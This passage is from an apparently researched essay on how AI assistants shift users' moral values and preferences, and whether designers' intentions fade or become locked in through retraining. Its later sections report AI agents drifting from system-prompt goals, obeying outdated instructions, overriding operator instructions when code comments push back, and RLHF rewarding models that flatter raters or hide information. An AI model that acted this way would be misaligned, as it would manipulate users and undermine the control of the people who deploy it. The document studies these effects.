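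The researchers then estimated indirect effects, which combine how much a chatbot changed a leaning with how strongly that leaning was associated with people's policy views. By strengthening rule-based leanings, the rules chatbot made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies, by 0.22 to 0.50 points on a seven-point scale. The outcomes chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any of them. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules prefer to leave things as they are because they want to avoid actively doing wrong. The survey presented every policy as new, so this would explain why the same people became less supportive of both gun restrictions and the death penalty. People who think in terms of outcomes can still disagree about what a policy would lead to.

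If this is right, a company that gives its assistant firm moral rules to keep it safe could unintentionally make users warier of new laws. The company's intention would affect people's politics but would not control the result.

The evidence for such a spillover is weaker than the evidence that the chatbots changed people's verdicts. Lyu and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random but could not assign the leanings, so something else may explain why people with stronger rule-based leanings liked the policies less. People who used the rules chatbot also ended up with weaker outcome-based leanings than those who used no chatbot, which might have affected their policy views too. Because participants rated the policies in the same session, the study can't show whether any effect on their policy views lasted.

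Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could make people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient. They recruited 53 participants at the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate how immoral eight acts were on a nine-point scale. One act was a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. In the other four, it discussed neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

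When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Ratings of the acts that participants had not discussed didn't change significantly. The ratings at follow-up did not differ significantly from the ones just after the conversation, although Teng and colleagues write that the effects strengthened over time, based on larger effect sizes at follow-up. Only 47 people returned, and only 26 of them had given the low ratings needed for the strictness comparison, so the apparent growth may well be due to chance.

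Another weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one when asked again, whatever happens in between, so this tendency could look like persuasion. The undiscussed acts are only a partial check on this, because their ratings averaged near the middle to begin with, so falls in high ratings and rises in low ones would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled the problem out, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have been a more convincing safeguard.

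Participants changed their views on how immoral the acts were, but not reliably on how much punishment the acts deserved. Teng and colleagues point out that they had told the chatbot to target only immorality, and that punishment is a separate judgement. Even so, the result suggests a change in judgements of particular acts more than in general values. Participants also found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The researchers infer that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them, although someone could notice it and still like the chatbot.

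In both experiments, people's judgements moved in the direction of the researchers' instructions. An ordinary assistant usually has no instructions to change anyone's morals.

### A shift that nobody asked for

Rahman and colleagues tested whether chatbots affect people's values even when the chatbots are told to take no side. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers facing real dilemmas. One stranger had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where his partner wanted to live. Each participant advised on three dilemmas and answered 19 questions from Schwartz's questionnaire after each one, with no question repeated.

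Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to help people think without ever recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations in the dilemma.

Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a chatbot moved towards the personal side of Schwartz's circle. The shift on the six-point scale was 0.43 points for ChatGPT (*d* = 0.51), 0.38 for Claude (*d* = 0.46) and 0.31 for Gemini (*d* = 0.37). All the groups started on the social side, and the three chatbot groups ended on the personal side. By the end of the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences from the readers had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points.

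Most of the shift came from higher ratings for self-enhancement. Adjusted scores for self-transcendence fell, but the unadjusted ratings hardly changed, as happens when someone raises only one of their ratings. The chatbots made people give more weight to ambition and success without clearly making them care less about others.

This shift is similar in size to those in experiments designed to change people's values. Rahman and colleagues cite a review that found small to medium effects in 25 such experiments, which named particular values or prompted people to think about them. One 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others still had a detectable effect four weeks later, whereas the chatbots' effect disappeared within a single session of about half an hour.

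A brief shift in someone's priorities can have lasting consequences if they make a decision during it. A man who accepts a job far away while talking to a chatbot may live with that choice for years, even if his priorities are back to normal by the evening.

The three models come from different companies, yet they moved people in much the same direction around Schwartz's circle. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models share a bias. Earlier tests of commercial models found that their answers resemble the values of Western, educated, rich and democratic societies, which put relatively high weight on autonomy and achievement.

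But the direction may have come from the activity rather than the models. All three groups used the same instructions and opening question. Discussing a dilemma also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, which only restated points already in the dilemma. Ten minutes with a thoughtful friend might have had the same effect, and a comparison with human discussion partners would help to settle this.

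The four-step argument requires evidence such as AI assistants shifting users' values in the same direction without anyone having requested it. If every company's assistant moved users towards valuing personal success, a company that wanted to leave its users' values alone would fail to do so, and rival assistants would not cancel out each other's influence in the way Hayek expected.

However, the result supports only the weaker reading of the argument's second step, that designers' intentions have not set the direction of change, and doesn't show that they couldn't. Rahman and colleagues did not try telling the models to bring out social values, which the experiments by Lyu and Teng suggest might work. The study was also too small to show that the three models have equal effects. The largest gap between them was 0.15 points, and the researchers could reliably have detected only gaps of about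 0.37 points or more.

### Writing assistants that favour one side

AI can also influence people through the words it suggests. Email programs and word processors now offer ways to finish a sentence, and these may favour one opinion. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others were shown suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue for one side.

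Afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect was *d* = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Laziness doesn't seem to explain this, since participants took only 11.5% of their sentences entirely from the assistant, and its slant also showed in the posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing. Only 30% of participants noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant contradicted their opinion, and only 10% noticed when it agreed with them.

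Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave their assistant a strong slant, and 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended side. A commercial assistant would probably be less consistent. But the researchers also point out that a language model may be "opinionated by accident", in which case it could shift users' attitudes in a direction that nobody at the company chose.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, using two experiments with 2,582 participants. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools, and those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its view on a five-point scale. Another group read a list of the same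 arguments before writing, and their views shifted less. The views of the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and told others just afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in opinion, so people could know about the influence and still be open to it, like Zaire with her baby advertisements. Without such warnings, people rarely suspect bias, since Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of users called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

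Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or have one side's arguments fresh in their minds. The shift among people who accepted no suggestions fits the last explanation best, though the suggestions may also have affected what those people wrote in their own words. The experiments measured attitudes soon after writing, so they can't show whether the effect lasts or adds up with repeated use.

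Users may not reject an assistant that misrepresents them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about politics with and without AI. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI judged writers to be more opinionated, competent and privileged when they had used it. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning about them. When the researchers trained reward models to reduce the distortions people objected to, users accepted the text less often. A company that intended its assistant to represent people faithfully might therefore have to offer a less popular product. In a further test with 8,798 readers, AI writing that distorted more was also more persuasive, so the assistant can influence people who have never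 used it.

### Moral verdicts in real conversations

These experiments told people what to discuss or write about. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead looked at how often people let an AI make moral judgements for them in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025.

Sharma and colleagues define a value judgement as distorted if it is not true to the person's own values. Those values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers measured the potential for distortion. They rated this potential as none if the AI helped a user work out her own values and mild if she occasionally asked for its opinion. They rated it as moderate if she regularly used the AI to decide what was right, for example by asking whether she was a good person, and severe if she systematically relied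 on its moral judgement.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers used AI models to read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. In a comparison with human ratings, over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since "moderate" and "severe" would count as a match.

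Sharma and colleagues found that between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgements. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would mean at least 10,000 a day. They also rated the potential for false beliefs and for actions that don't reflect a person's values. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software. Users commonly asked who was in the wrong in a quarrel, and the AI described a partner as "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users seldom disagreed with its verdict.

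Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in about 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions that didn't reflect their values in about 0.018%, but they found no distorted value judgements. Their method would probably have missed such a case, because it relied on signs within the same conversation, such as a user's regret. Someone whose values had changed would judge the change by their new values and might not regret it. The researchers warn that distortion can happen without people being aware of it.

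The rates don't show that Claude changed anyone's values either. A man who asks whether he treated his sister badly may accept the answer and still care about the same things, and he may even learn to act on his values better. To find out whether users' values changed, researchers would have to measure them before and after users started asking for such verdicts, and compare the results with those of similar people who didn't ask.

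The study gives clearer evidence about which conversations users rate highly. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up than average. Training on these ratings could therefore encourage a model to give moral verdicts. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, although different kinds of users may have been giving feedback by then.

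### Values over the years

Outside the laboratory, people's values usually change slowly. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, by Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), used data on 1,209 German peace activists and a representative sample of Germans, and found that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than earlier in life. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* notes that the two German datasets span 18 and 26 years, and that only a handful of studies have followed adults' values over time.

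Even large changes in people's circumstances may leave their values much as they were. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* quotes an eight-year study of 270 young adults by Vecchione and colleagues, who found "substantial stability in basic personal values" despite the many transitions at that age. According to *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Schwartz lists three likely sources of value change in adults: physical decline with age, personal events such as marriage or retirement, and events that affect a whole society, such as wars and pandemics.

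Given this record, the shift that Rahman and colleagues measured looks like a temporary change in which values were on people's minds. The changes that Lyu and Teng found lasted two weeks, but they concerned judgements of the dilemmas or acts that people had discussed. None of these experiments shows that AI changed anyone's general values for longer than one session.

However, the long-term studies can't show that people's values are safe from AI. The German data end in 2017 and the 12-year panel in 2020, before chatbots came into wide use. A daily assistant might also be more like a change in society than like a single conversation.

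Rank correlation, the usual measure of stability, could also miss the kind of change that Rahman and colleagues found. If AI moved everyone 0.4 points towards personal success, everyone would keep the same rank and the correlation would not change. To detect such a shift, researchers would have to compare the average values of people who use AI with those of similar people who don't, which becomes harder as more people use AI.

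## Whether a designer's influence fades or lasts

Small changes in what people want could still matter if they accumulate over many rounds of use and retraining. According to the third step of the four-step argument, users' changed wants then gradually replace the designers' plans. But the designers influence those wants too, so repeated retraining could instead spread and preserve the designers' intentions.

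Value drift is a gradual change in the values of people or AI systems, where nobody chose the overall change. A society's values drift if each generation is a little less religious than its parents, even though nobody set out to make the society secular. An AI system's values drift if each round of retraining makes it slightly more flattering. An AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself, can also move away from its instructions during a single long task. Researchers call this goal drift.

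Lock-in means that values or preferences have become very hard to change. Values can drift for decades before they lock in, so evidence of lock-in isn't automatically evidence that designers keep their influence. They keep it only if the locked-in values still depend on what they intended.

### A toy model of retraining

A toy model shows how the result depends on a few rates. It is an illustration, not evidence, and its numbers are invented. Let *d* be how much an assistant challenges its users, and *p* how much they want to be challenged. The company originally intends *d* = 1. Outside pressure from friends, schools and rival products pulls users towards *m* = 0, which is also where they start. In each round, both positions change:

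new *p* = *p* + *a*(*d* − *p*) + *b*(*m* − *p*)

new *d* = *d* + *c*(*p* − *d*)

Here *a* is the assistant's influence on users, *b* is the strength of outside pressure, and *c* is how far retraining moves the assistant towards its users.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside pressure, no retraining | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 | *p* = 0.18, *d* = 1 | *p* = 0.20, *d* = 1 |
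| Outside pressure and retraining | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | *p* = 0.10, *d* = 0.42 | *p* = 0.01, *d* = 0.02 |
| Retraining, no outside pressure | 0.02 | 0 | 0.08 | *p* = 0.18, *d* = 0.30 | *p* = 0.20, *d* = 0.20 |

Without retraining, users settle where the two pulls balance, at *a*/(*a* + *b*) = 0.2. If the company had intended the opposite, *d* = −1, they would have settled at −0.2. The company's intention therefore has a lasting effect, although users move only a fifth of the way towards it.

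With both outside pressure and retraining, the influence of the designer's original intention disappears. Outside pressure keeps pulling users back to 0, retraining moves the assistant toward them, and nobody renews the original aim. Its remaining influence halves about every 20 rounds. This is the case the four-step argument predicts. Any positive *b* and *c* eventually lead to the same result, but this can take a long time. If *a* is 0.02 and both *b* and *c* are 0.01, each halving takes about 260 rounds, or about 260 years for a company that retrains once a year.

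Without outside pressure, the assistant and its users move towards each other until they meet at *a*/(*a* + *c*) = 0.2, and they stay there. The original intention permanently affects where they meet, since starting from *d* = −1 would have led to −0.2. But the company has lost control, because it wanted 1 and even its own product ended up at 0.2.

Users' positions in this last case are identical in every round to those in the case without retraining, so a survey of users could not distinguish a company that still holds to its plan from one that has drifted most of the way to its users. But if the assistant were taken away, outside pressure would return the first company's users to 0, while the second company's users would stay at 0.2 because nothing pulls them back.

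The model treats all users as one person and assumes the company never changes its mind about *c*, although OpenAI overruled its users in April 2025 and gave in to them in August. It leaves out chance events, rival companies with different aims, and the possibility that pushing people in one direction makes them want the opposite. It also assumes outside pressure is fixed, but AI may change the friends, schools and newspapers that exert it.

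*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Google DeepMind researchers, uses equations of the same form. In its model, *d* is the assistant's estimate of its user's values, and *m* is the set of values that would suit her circumstances. If those circumstances change steadily, her values lag behind *m* by (*a* + *c*)/(*bc*) rounds. At the paper's default settings (*a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.05, *c* = 0.1), the lag is 40 rounds, compared with 20 if the assistant had no influence on her.

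The researchers also describe value lock-in after a sudden change in circumstances, but in these equations it is a long delay rather than a permanent state. The remaining gap halves about every 30 rounds at the default settings, and about every 90 if *a* is 0.5. A faster *c* speeds up her recovery, because the assistant sooner stops holding her to values she is already giving up. With retraining and outside pressure, a faster *c* also erases the company's original intention sooner. A company therefore has to trade responsiveness to its users against preserving its original plan.

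### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect designers' influence to fade even if every company keeps its own assistant to its original purpose. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions cannot work without human labour and thought. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them and keep them fairly content. If it could fund itself by taxing AI companies' profits, it would have less reason to do either.

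Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Harmful ideologies have often spread, but an ideology that ruined its communities tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a lasting ideology could be. If AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas by themselves, an idea no longer needs healthy human communities to survive. They also expect the institutions to undermine one another, for example if companies use the wealth they gain from AI to influence the laws that might have restrained them.

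Kulveit and colleagues give "Sydney" as an early example of such an idea. Sydney was an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, can now take on a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. Microsoft did not design this personality or intend to pass it on to Meta. Kulveit and colleagues add, however, that companies now usually adjust their products to prevent it. The example therefore shows that an unintended pattern can spread through the culture, and that designers can still keep it away from most of their users.

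Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out how people notice what is happening, argue about it and organise against it. He draws on the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through. He also mentions reactance, people's tendency to resist when they feel their freedom is being restricted. He thinks the least plausible part of the story is that a society would slide towards disaster without serious conflict.

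Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this. They expect competitors to displace those who resist AI, and think AI could make it harder for people to coordinate. Jedlička is still right that they have not shown that resistance would be too weak. But resistance would not necessarily protect designers' intentions. In August 2025, users' protests made OpenAI bring back a model it had meant to retire. In the toy model, an organised public would add to the outside pressure, and the company's original aim would fade faster unless the public shared it.

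### Drift without manipulation

Values also drift without AI. In *Our Big Oops*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a culture stays healthy only if something corrects its harmful changes quickly enough. Three hundred years ago, he says, the world had hundreds of thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures. If one adopted habits that made it less likely to survive, a neighbour soon replaced it after a war, famine or epidemic. Most of these cultures have since merged into one that the world's elites share, and peace and wealth have made it rare for a culture to die out. Activists have also changed norms quickly, for reasons that have little to do with survival. Because cultures now vary less, face weaker selection and change faster, Hanson expects norms to drift into forms that harm the societies that hold them, and his main example is low fertility.

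If Hanson is right, a designer's intentions are at risk even if the assistant never manipulates anyone, because the designers, their successors and their customers all belong to the drifting culture. If current trends continue, he expects small, insular religious groups such as the Amish to dominate the world in a few centuries, and then to start drifting themselves. The Amish have been doubling every twenty years. Three centuries at that rate would multiply a group by about 33,000, and its descendants might have little interest in what a software company intended in 2026.

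An obvious objection to Hanson's argument is that people can correct a bad norm without waiting for the culture that holds it to die out. Medicine, for instance, lets them survive plagues without relying on selection between cultures. Such correction works best for problems that people recognise and agree on. Low fertility is at least widely known, but a drift that changed people's standards for recognising problems would be much harder to correct. Hanson's argument also concerns norms that help a society survive. A company's intention might fade because people had found something better, in which case the drift would not be a decline.

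An AI system could contribute to such drift while sincerely trying to do what its users want. Suppose a man asks a helpful assistant for ever more persuasive arguments for his political party. It provides them, and after a year he can no longer take the other side seriously. The assistant is as helpful as its designers intended, yet it has damaged his ability to work out what he values.

How bad this is depends partly on what values are. If there are facts about what is good for someone that don't depend on what he wants, an assistant that merely follows his wishes can help him get those facts wrong. If there are only his preferences, including those about how he should change, then a change he is content with is a smaller loss.

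One remedy would be to separate the people whose values matter from events that might distort those values. AI systems could run businesses and deal with competitors for these people while they think at their own pace, then hand over the proceeds when they are ready. This assumes that the systems reliably do what people want. It also requires people to care how their values change, and most give that little thought. This lack of interest may be the harder part of the problem, because a company that builds a protected place for reflection still cannot make its customers want to use it.

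### Storing values exactly

The case for lasting influence is that software, unlike people, can be copied exactly. A founder ages, forgets and dies, and her successors interpret her wishes in their own way. If an AI system's goals were cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking, it could go on learning while its goals stayed unchanged in a file. If someone kept three copies of that file, each with a one in 1,000 chance of an error at any given place, a program could compare them and always go with the majority. Two or more copies would be wrong at that place only about three times in a million, and more copies would reduce the risk further.

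Whatever goals today's language models have are spread over billions of numbers that also store their knowledge of grammar and geography, so further training can change the goals as well as the knowledge. But a company can keep a copy of the entire model and return to it, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it restored an earlier version of GPT-4o within days of releasing one that flattered users. A more capable system could use an old copy of itself to check whether each new version still pursued the original goals.

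Designers' stored values would have little influence over outcomes unless someone had the power to put them into effect and kept wanting to. Highly capable AI might meet both conditions, since a ruler who relied on AI officials and soldiers with fixed goals would not have to fear that the next generation would think differently. Forethought's *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* gives a probability of over one in three that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, will start within ten years. It predicts that many new ways of making values persist would follow in quick succession.

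One objection is that those who lock in their values will lose to rivals who can still change. A company whose assistant could never depart from its 2026 design would probably have few customers by 2040. This is a good reason to doubt that an ordinary company in a competitive market could lock anything in. The objection is weaker for a government or company that had already defeated its rivals, or for a system that changed its methods freely and kept only its goals fixed.

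In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson points out that even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so its values would not last forever. But a billion years is so long that this limit offers little reassurance to anyone worried about lock-in.

Timing is a more serious difficulty for designers, because exact copying preserves whatever values a system has when someone decides to preserve them. If a company locked in its assistant's values after retraining it on users' ratings for ten years, it would make the drift from those years permanent, as in the toy model's third case, where both sides stay at 0.2.

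### Beliefs that return to their source

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose a way that beliefs could become locked in without anyone intending it. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that a certain herb cures colds. The company trains the next version on what users say, and the new version tells her that the herb works. She takes this as independent confirmation, although it partly repeats her own opinion. She becomes more certain and says so more firmly, which leads the following version to endorse the herb more strongly.

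In their mathematical model, one AI adviser and *N* − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes her own imperfect measurements of it. The AI makes none and only combines what people tell it. Let λ₁ be how much weight the AI gives to each person's stated belief, and λ₂ how much weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges to the truth if

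(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1

If the product of the number of people and the two weights is greater than 1, the group has zero chance of converging to the truth. People count the same evidence repeatedly, and their growing confidence outweighs any new measurements. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1. If both weights rise to 0.2, the product is 4, and the group becomes certain of something false.

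The result depends heavily on how λ₁ changes as the group grows. If λ₁ stayed the same, any popular assistant would be far over the threshold. If the AI instead gave all its users together only as much weight as one person, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the product would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually give each opinion less weight in a larger group. They also say that fact-checking and sources of AI knowledge that don't depend on users counteract lock-in.

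This model does not include designers' intentions. The belief that locks in comes from errors in people's early measurements, which the loop magnifies, so the designers have no lasting influence beyond having built the loop. The model also concerns questions that have a true answer. There may be no true answer to how much reassurance an assistant should give, in which case people's own experience would not pull them back towards any particular view.

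Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of such a loop in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They sorted the concepts in users' messages into a tree, from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. If the loop narrows people's thinking, diversity should fall over time and start falling faster when a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

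The results are mixed. The diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes with data, though one of these results depended on how the researchers measured diversity. They also followed the most active 1% of users individually. For these users, diversity fell after version changes on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

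Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why diversity fell at those dates. A new version might be better at certain tasks and attract more messages about them, which would narrow the conversations without changing what anyone believes. What people type to a chatbot is also weak evidence of what they value. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* therefore gives a reason to look for the loop in better data, but does not show that the loop has changed anyone's values.

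### Simulated societies

Researchers can't watch real people for a hundred rounds of retraining, so they have simulated societies with language models. Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano play people with different opinions on questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that had seen and summarised all their opinions. On all four questions, the group converged near one end of the scale. On one question, opinions averaged about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 at the start and were around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

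If the agents had only averaged their opinions, the group would have stayed near 0.5. The feedback loop or GPT-4.1-Nano's own leanings on the question could have pushed them to an extreme.

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, give a reason to suspect the model's leanings. They created about 1,200 characters based on real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, and had three language models play them in nearly 4,000 conversations. One character might be traditional and care most about economic and physical security, while another might be secular and care more about self-expression. After each conversation, the character's memory recorded how the discussion had affected its values.

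By a strict standard, between 55% and 68% of the characters failed to express their assigned values in their first two conversations, and only 2% to 6% drifted in later ones. The final society still differed greatly from the survey. Characters with moderate values on both scales made up 19.8% of the survey but only 7% to 13% of the final society, while the share of traditional, security-minded characters was 10.3% in the survey and 18% to 39% at the end. Most of this mismatch was present from the beginning, but a researcher who compared only the assigned and final values might conclude that conversation had caused it.

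All three models shifted their characters in the same direction, so they probably share a bias. Characters instructed to be persuasive had about three to five times the odds of failing to express their assigned values. Atif and colleagues used another language model to judge the values, so the percentages are approximate. They also warn against reading the simulations as a record of how human values change.

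Adding people may change the results. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which groups repeatedly revised stories. Groups made up only of AI systems lost diversity, while groups that included people balanced creativity and diversity better. The paper also cites preliminary evidence that mixed groups end up less polarised. Studies of groups made up only of language models may therefore overstate how quickly opinions converge when people are involved. But people don't always have a moderating effect, since Glickman and Sharot found in 2025 that interacting with AI can magnify small biases in people's judgement.

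Simulations can show that a mechanism is possible and what it depends on, but they can't measure the rates for real people. In the toy model, those rates determine whether a designer's intention disappears in 20 rounds or survives for centuries.

### Goal drift in AI agents

Experiments with AI agents don't have this problem when the question is about the agents themselves. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set the goal of maximising profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressured the models to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted towards the environmental goal, but seven newer models and variants hardly drifted.

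The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal, and showed them the record of its decisions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting in the same direction. Two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before answering usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. In a simulated emergency room, the effect of such a record depended heavily on the setting.

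An old record can also preserve an intention that its designer has given up. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, following the earlier instruction instead of the current one.

Some drift may be a sign of the designer's lasting influence. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 12 programming tasks. The agents had an instruction that favoured one value over another, while comments in the code argued for the opposite value. When the instruction was to save time by skipping a security check, GPT-5 mini disobeyed it more and more often, and in every run by the ninth task. When the instruction favoured security and the comments argued for speed,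 it mostly obeyed.

The values that won, security and privacy, are ones that AI companies generally try to instil in training, so the company's training apparently outlasted the operator's instruction. But Grok Code Fast 1 gave up protecting users' privacy when comments argued that this protection made the data less useful. Saebo and colleagues point out that anyone who can edit the code could exploit an agent's values, for example by inventing a security problem to stop it from following legitimate orders. They tested only three pairs of values, in small projects that forced a choice between the two values in each pair.

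Goal drift is often less gradual than value drift in the toy model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which its mistakes compound and it rarely recovers. The survey also attributes drift to agents compressing the record of their earlier work to save space, which can silently remove material that kept them to their goal.

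These experiments test whether an AI system keeps to a goal over tens of steps, with no retraining and no users whose wants are changing. They therefore cover only one part of the loop between companies and users. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet studied the full cycle, in which AI makes people's output more alike and that output then trains the next AI. It adds that many proposed safeguards rely on data from people whom AI has not influenced, who may soon be hard to find.

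Qiu and colleagues suggest that companies with their own chatbots are best placed to run the missing experiment. A company could randomly assign some users to an assistant that it never retrains and others to one that it retrains every month on that group's ratings, then measure both groups' preferences for several years. If it also gave some assistants a different initial aim, it could see whether the difference in their users' preferences grew, shrank or stayed the same. It could then withdraw the assistants from some people in each group to see whether their preferences returned to what they were before.

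## Objectives and rules that limit influence on preferences

Most of the companies in the earlier examples wanted to build a popular feed or assistant, and changed people's preferences as a side effect. A company could also have an intention about the change itself. It might decide, for example, that its assistant shouldn't make any user want reassurance more than they would have without the assistant. To act on this in training, the company has to turn it into something a program can score and decide whose evaluation counts when a user's preferences change.

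### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight training objectives using their DR-MDP model. In this model, a system's actions can change a person's cognitive state and therefore change the points she gives.

| Objective | What the system tries to achieve | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | The highest total when she scores each step as she feels at the time | Rewards turning her into someone who gives higher scores |
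| Final | The highest total when she scores every step as she feels at the end | Ignores everything she objected to earlier |
| Initial | The highest total when her original self scores every step | Can lock in her first preferences or push her away from them |
| Natural-shifts | The highest total when each step gets the average score of the states she might have been in by then without the system, weighted by their probability | Can't help her improve on that development, and may still influence her |
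| Constrained real-time | The highest real-time total that leaves her development as it would have been without the system | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Myopic | The highest score for the present step alone, as she feels now | Can reward clickbait, and can't plan ahead |
| Privileged | The highest total by the standards of one cognitive state that the designer picks | Someone has to pick it, and serving it can still change her |
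| ParetoUD | A result that every version of her finds at least as good as inaction | May permit only inaction |

The usual form of RLHF resembles the final objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have affected their judgement. A model can therefore raise its score by flattering its raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

The final objective can reward manipulation in even fewer steps than the real-time objective. With real-time scoring, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist scores higher than doing nothing only over three or more steps. With final scoring, one step is enough, because Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist after seeing a single conspiracy theory and then gives that step 100 points, whereas if the system does nothing, his preferences stay the same and he gives the step 10.

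The privileged objective resembles Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should serve what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Nobody has ever been in that condition, so a designer who adopts this standard has to guess what people would want.

### The poet who hates poetry

Carroll and colleagues use an example adapted from Parfit to show that an AI system may change a person's preferences even when its training scores everything by her original ones. Such training seems to give the system no reason to change them, because it ignores any new preferences she acquires.

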